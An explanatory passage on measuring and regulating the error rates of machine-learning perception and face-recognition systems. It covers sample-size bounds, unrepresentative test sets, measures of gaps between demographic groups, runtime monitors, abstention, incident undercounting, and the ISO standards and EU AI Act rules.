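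## How such errors are assessed

An operator has to test a system before using it and keep monitoring it afterwards to find out how often it makes mistakes and whom they affect. A lawsuit over one arrest can't show either of these things.

The operator should first check that the task is answerable, because an error rate means little if the input doesn't determine the answer. A simple check is to show several experts exactly what the network will receive and ask them to label it independently. Frequent disagreement suggests that the input lacks the necessary information or that the labels are unclear. This check isn't conclusive, because networks recognise some things that experts can't, such as race in a chest X-ray, and people can agree about which faces look angry but be wrong about who is angry. The test labels should therefore come from a source other than the picture, such as a birth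 certificate or a biopsy.

### Failure rates and sample size

Suppose a system fails at a true rate p and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For a small p, the solution is approximately

p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system that completes 30,000 trials without a failure therefore has an upper limit of 3 / 30,000, or 0.01 per cent. If its true rate were higher than that, the test would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one failure.

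If a system completes 30,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.01 per cent. A group that makes up 1 per cent of those trials accounts for only 300 of them, so its upper limit is about 1 per cent, a hundred times higher. If the group's true failure rate were 0.5 per cent, the test would still have a 22 per cent chance of finding no failures in the group. To bring the group's limit down to 0.01 per cent, testers would need 30,000 trials from the group itself, either by recruiting its members deliberately or by running three million trials on the general population. A single failure in the group would raise its limit to about 4.7 / n, where n is the group's number of trials, or 1.6 per cent for 300 trials.

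In the British tests of police software, Idemia's algorithm made no errors over a range of thresholds. If each of the 401 volunteers counts as one trial, the upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 0.7 per cent overall, but nearly 6 per cent for the 51 Black men.

Safety engineers often need to show very low failure rates. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists the rates that various industries tolerate, including one failure in 10 million flight hours for an aircraft and one in 100 million driving hours for a road vehicle. Confirming the second figure by testing alone would take 300 million hours of driving without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years, and a software update could make the result obsolete. These targets apply to dangerous failures of a whole vehicle, not to wrong labels. Goldman and Tsotsos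 acknowledge that other parts of a car may catch a network's mistake.

Engineers can try to reach very low miss rates by combining detectors. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in 100 million. But the errors may not be independent. For example, a parked van can hide a child from both sensors.

At 30 frames per second, 30,000 frames of video last less than 17 minutes and may show only a few dozen people. A detector that recognises a person in one frame will probably recognise them in the next, so testers should count people or journeys instead of frames.

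### Why image datasets are rarely random samples

The 3 / n rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the system will encounter in use. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image datasets almost never meet this condition. The people who build them usually choose a list of categories, decide how many pictures each should contain, and fill the categories from search engines or with their own cameras. Statisticians call this quota sampling. It gives reliable estimates only under four conditions:

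- The categories capture whatever affects a picture's chance of entering the dataset.
- Within each category, the selection is close to random.
- The true size of each category is known from a reliable outside source.
- The pictures that nobody would ever collect have similar error rates to those that people do collect.

Nobody can check the last condition directly, because doing so would require the missing pictures.

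A test can give the wrong error rate if its pictures differ from what the detector encounters in use, and collecting more pictures in the same way doesn't correct this. Suppose a car's detector misses 1 per cent of people by day and 10 per cent at night. A third of the people it encounters in use appear at night, but only 5 per cent of those in the test pictures do. The miss rate is 1.45 per cent in the test and 4 per cent in use. A million more pictures with the same mix would only make the wrong figure more precise. Testers who know how often the car drives at night can reweight the results, but they can't do this for conditions that nobody recorded, such as wet roads or dark coats.

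Goldman and Tsotsos cite a study in which researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and another collection by following the original procedures. Existing classifiers did much worse on the new pictures.

A hospital can assess a network better by testing it on every X-ray the hospital takes in a year. If the hospital's X-rays change little from year to year, that year's X-rays are a reasonable random sample of its future images, though not of any other hospital's. A network that relies on whether an X-ray came from the portable machine would still pass this test.

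A border agency or a carmaker can get a true random sample of recent use by saving a random share of the pictures its systems take and having people label them. Even an unrepresentative test can reveal faults and show how two algorithms compare on the same pictures. Goldman and Tsotsos therefore go too far when they conclude that there is little statistical foundation for evaluating models on withheld test images and recommend examining how models reach their decisions instead. Examining a network's decisions is useful for finding shortcuts, but it doesn't give the operator a failure rate. It can also be inconclusive, as it was when researchers looked for the cue that reveals race in X-rays.

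### Measuring gaps between groups

With only two groups, testers can report either the difference between the groups' error rates or the ratio. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), illustrates both. False match rates of 1 and 3 per cent differ by 2 percentage points or a factor of 3, while false non-match rates of 10 and 20 per cent differ by 10 points or a factor of 2. The gap in false match rates is therefore the larger of the two as a ratio but the smaller as a difference.

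More groups require a summary. NIST divides people by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes when it measures false matches, which makes 50 groups. Its summaries include the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's, and the ratio of the worst rate to the geometric mean. The geometric mean of n rates is the nth root of their product. NIST also uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Its usual formula is

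G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² × x̄)

where the x values are the groups' rates, n is the number of groups and x̄ is the ordinary mean. The coefficient is 0 when all groups have the same rate. NIST's description leaves out the 2 in the denominator, which would double every value but wouldn't change the ranking of algorithms.

The next table applies these measures to three invented algorithms, each tested on four groups. The rates are false matches per 100,000 comparisons.

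| Algorithm | Rates for the four groups | Worst / best | Worst / geometric mean | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 10, 10 | 10.0 | 1.78 | 0.22 |
| B | 2, 2, 10, 10 | 5.0 | 2.24 | 0.33 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 14 | 3.5 | 2.56 | 0.29 |

For algorithm A, the geometric mean is the fourth root of 1 × 10 × 10 × 10, which is 5.62, and 10 / 5.62 = 1.78.

Each measure ranks a different algorithm as the most unequal. Algorithm A is the most unequal by the worst-to-best ratio, because one group does unusually well. By the ratio to the geometric mean it is C, where one group does much worse than the other three, and by the Gini coefficient it is B, where half the groups do better than the other half. If the main concern is that one group will be falsely suspected much more often than the others, the ratio to the geometric mean is the most useful of the three. A supplier could choose whichever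 measure made its product look best, so a buyer should specify the measure before the test.

None of these measures reflects how common the errors are. If all of C's rates were a thousand times lower, its three scores would stay the same, although the algorithm would harm far fewer people. The two ratios also have no finite value when a group has no errors, because one divides by the lowest rate and the other by the geometric mean, and both are then zero. This would happen with the results of the British tests, in which Cognitec's software produced no false positives for white men.

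Chance can create apparent gaps between groups' error rates. Suppose four groups of 300 people all have a true error rate of 1 per cent. Testers might still count 1, 3, 3 and 5 errors, which gives a worst-to-best ratio of 5. The problem grows with the number of groups, because the highest and lowest of 50 uncertain rates will usually be farther apart than those of four. Testers should therefore publish each group's rate and its margin of error alongside any summary.

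### Weighting errors by their consequences

Suppose that two detectors are tested on the same 10,000 objects. The first confuses buses with lorries 195 times and misses five people, making 200 errors in total. The second makes 100 such confusions and misses 20 people, making 120 errors. If a missed person counts as 100 times as serious as a confused vehicle, the first detector scores 195 + 500 = 695 and the second scores 100 + 2,000 = 2,100. The second is about three times as dangerous by this measure, although it is more accurate. The weights should match those that engineers used to set the detection threshold.

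*Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (Tian, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepInspect, a tool that finds labels a network is likely to confuse when a buyer has pictures but no correct labels for them. For each label that the network gives, DeepInspect records how often each of the network's internal units is active. If the patterns for two labels are very similar, it reports that the network may confuse them. It also looks for labels whose patterns are much closer to one group's than to another's. In one network, the pattern for "baby" was much closer to the pattern for "woman" than to the one for "man", and the network often mislabelled men holding babies as women.

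On average, about 73 per cent of the confusions and 67 per cent of the biases that DeepInspect reported were real. That is accurate enough for a buyer to choose which pictures to check by hand, but not to estimate an error rate.

Engineers often don't know exactly how likely a hazard is or how much harm it would cause. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software that contains machine-learned models, explains that rough categories, such as "unlikely" and "severe", are usually enough to decide which hazards to deal with first. Engineers can work forwards from each possible wrong prediction to the dangers it could create, or backwards from an accident to the mistakes that could cause it. Working backwards from the crash in Tempe leads to the discarded positions and the one-second delay, which would not appear in a list of the network's wrong labels.

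The chapter also warns against equating a model's reliability with the system's safety. Its example, from the engineer Nancy Leveson, is a tank of flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas at high pressure makes even a tank with thinner walls safer. Driving slowly near schools is a similar safeguard.

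### Monitoring a system in use

Tests before release can't cover every condition a system will encounter, so engineers add software that checks for problems during use. The simplest kind measures the quality of the input. If a picture is too dark or blurred, for example, the software can request another or warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's software does this well enough in glare and fog.

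An input check can also treat groups unequally. If a passport gate rejects underexposed pictures and its camera often underexposes dark skin, dark-skinned travellers will have to retry more often or join another queue. The false non-match rate could still look equal across groups because the gate never compares the rejected pictures. ISO/IEC therefore counts failures to capture a usable picture, and how long a person takes to get through, as part of performance.

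Other monitors look for unfamiliar inputs. A monitor may compare a network's numerical representation of a picture with those from its training data, and raise a warning if they are far apart. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such methods, distinguishes several kinds of unfamiliarity that require different responses. If a dog crosses the road and the network has no label for dogs, it can't classify the dog correctly, so the car needs a response that doesn't depend on the right label. A backup sensor may help if the first one is faulty, but not if the detector learned from pictures taken in summer and now has to detect people in winter coats.

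Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they detect, rather than by how well they recognise unfamiliar data, because a network can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. For example, it may correctly label a bus in a colour it has never encountered but miss a pedestrian on an ordinary evening.

A system that suspects a mistake can abstain, which means withholding its answer. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, describe the tradeoff. Let ε be the share of all answers that are wrong without abstention, φₘ the share that are wrong and withheld, and φ꜀ the share that are right but withheld anyway. The share of inputs that still receive a wrong answer is

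ε − φₘ

and the total share withheld is φₘ + φ꜀. Suppose a network labels 10,000 frames and gets 100 wrong. A monitor withholds 80 of the wrong answers and 5 per cent of the 9,900 right ones, which is 495. Only 20 wrong answers remain, a reduction of 80 per cent, but 86 per cent of the 575 withheld answers were right.

The value of abstaining depends on what the system does next. Zoppi and colleagues suggest that a car whose network abstains on a road sign could use its location data or ask the driver to take over. A train can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. They also suggest emergency braking when a pedestrian detector withholds an answer. In the example above, at 30 frames per second, the monitor would withhold almost two answers every second, so a car that braked each time would be unusable. It would have to wait for several frames in a row with withheld answers, or slow down gently.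 Abstention doesn't help when the network doesn't propose a pedestrian as an object, because there is no answer to withhold.

### Abstention and group gaps

Abstaining can reduce the average error rate while widening the gap between groups. A network's margin measures how strongly its output favours the right answer, and is negative when the output favours a wrong one. Suppose the network abstains when its confidence is low, meaning that the margin is between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose also that the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

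| Average margin in the group | Errors without abstaining (%) | Cases withheld (%) | Errors among the remaining answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16 | 24 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 37 | 36 |
| −0.25 | 60 | 37 | 64 |

Abstaining nearly halves the error rate in the first group but barely reduces it in the second, so the gap between them grows from 24 to 27 percentage points. In the third group, abstaining raises the error rate among the remaining answers. The network is wrong more often than right about this group, and it tends to assign higher confidence to its mistakes than to its correct answers.

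Shortcuts can produce groups like the third. In the invented hospital, the network estimated the chance of pneumonia in patients with a doubtful shadow at 57 per cent if they had a portable X-ray and 10 per cent if they were X-rayed in the radiology department. If the hospital sends every case between 30 and 70 per cent to a doctor, the doctor will see the patients with portable X-rays, whose pneumonia the network would have detected anyway. The ill patients from the department will still get a confident all-clear.

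An improvement in the overall error rate doesn't show that anyone in a particular group is safer. Operators should therefore measure, for each group, the share of cases withheld and the error rate among the rest.

### Why incident reports undercount

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as the effect of reflective strips on automatic braking. But they are a poor basis for estimating error rates, because many errors are never reported.

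A false alarm usually attracts attention, but a missed disease may stay hidden for years, and another hospital may discover it. A person who loses a job or comes under suspicion may not know that software was involved. Staff who correct a mistake in time have little reason to record it, so near misses go unreported. The company that files a report may have a reason to define incidents narrowly, or may lack the data, as NHTSA suspects in Tesla's case. These gaps may differ between groups. If wealthier people are more likely to hire a lawyer who uncovers the error, their cases will be overrepresented in the reports.

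An audit can show how many errors go unreported. Suppose a network has labelled 20,000 scans as clear and doctors have reported ten missed cases. The hospital chooses 1,000 of those scans at random and asks specialists to examine them again. If the specialists find five missed cases, the best estimate for all 20,000 is 100, ten times the number reported. The estimate is rough because it is based on so few cases, and the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 230. Even so, the audit is much better evidence than the ten reports, and the hospital can repeat it for each group of patients.

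The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths and serious injuries, to the authorities. This should improve the record of the worst cases, but most wrong labels, including those that nearly caused an accident, do not count as serious incidents.

### Standards for cars and biometrics

International standards give developers a procedure but leave them most of the difficult decisions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, is about avoiding unreasonable risk from a system whose specification or performance is inadequate. It covers foreseeable misuse by drivers, but not cyberattacks or the faults covered by ISO 26262, according to the Swedish standards institute's page *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten*.

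Under ISO 21448, a carmaker identifies hazards, evaluates their risks and sets criteria for accepting the risk that remains. It then looks for weaknesses that could trigger those hazards, assesses whether the system is ready for release and keeps watching for problems after release. But a carmaker that sets lenient criteria can follow the standard and still release a detector that misses many children. ISO has marked the standard for revision.

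ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this approach to AI in cars. It covers designing and checking datasets, testing, and collecting data from cars in use. According to its introduction, it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for achieving an acceptably low risk, because applications vary so much and the technology changes quickly. Each project must instead argue, with evidence, that its own system is safe. The document focuses on machine learning but doesn't cover deep neural networks in detail.

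This flexibility is reasonable because a parking aid and a driverless taxi need different evidence, but it also makes compliance hard for outsiders to judge. A company's safety argument may be weak, and pedestrians cannot read it.

ISO/IEC 19795-10 is more specific about measurement. It requires testers to plan how to establish which group each person belongs to, choose and report a threshold, and estimate the uncertainty of any gap. The standard covers differences by characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and skin lightness. Its measures for more than two groups are the worst rate relative to the geometric mean and the Gini coefficient, so the disagreement between algorithms B and C can still arise in a report that follows the standard. The standard gives no guidance on how to find the causes of a gap, and measuring a gap as it prescribes does not determine how large a gap the buyer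 should accept. It also excludes systems that estimate age, sex or emotion, so it would not cover the Home Office's age-estimation software.

### The AI Act's rules on data and accuracy

Part of this will become law in the European Union. The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out the AI Act's rules on data for high-risk systems. Training and test data must suit the system's purpose, be sufficiently representative of what it will encounter, and contain as few errors and gaps as possible. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups the system is meant to be used on, and reflect where and in what setting it will be used. Providers must examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination, and take measures against them.

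Article 10 also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. A company selling an emotion detector would have to explain why it treats an annotator's opinion of a face as a measure of how the person feels. The article contains no more direct requirement to consider whether the task can be done at all.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout a system's life. Providers must state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance through backups. The article sets no maximum error rate or gap between groups. Another article, on instructions for users, requires performance figures for specific groups where appropriate, which leaves providers some room to decide that such figures aren't appropriate.

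Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both because the technical standards and national arrangements were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include face recognition by police and the screening of job applicants. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The amending law took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

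If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules start to apply, the system will have to comply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A police force could therefore use an unchanged face recognition system for more than two and a half years after the rules start to apply to new ones.

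The Omnibus also makes it easier to look for gaps. Testing whether software makes more mistakes about one ethnic group requires data on people's ethnicity, which European data protection law normally restricts. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may use the data only if strictly necessary and if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must protect the data and delete them afterwards. The extension does not require organisations to test for gaps, so they can still avoid finding out about them.

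Companies that follow harmonised standards, the official European standards linked to the Act, will be presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared by then, covering how companies manage quality. The rest were still in development, so providers don't yet have an official European method for showing that their data are representative or that their systems' accuracy is appropriate.

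Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act don't apply directly to cars, which have separate approval laws. When the Commission adopts new rules under those laws, it must take the Act's requirements into account. The woman in the dark coat will therefore depend mainly on vehicle regulation and the carmaker's own criteria.
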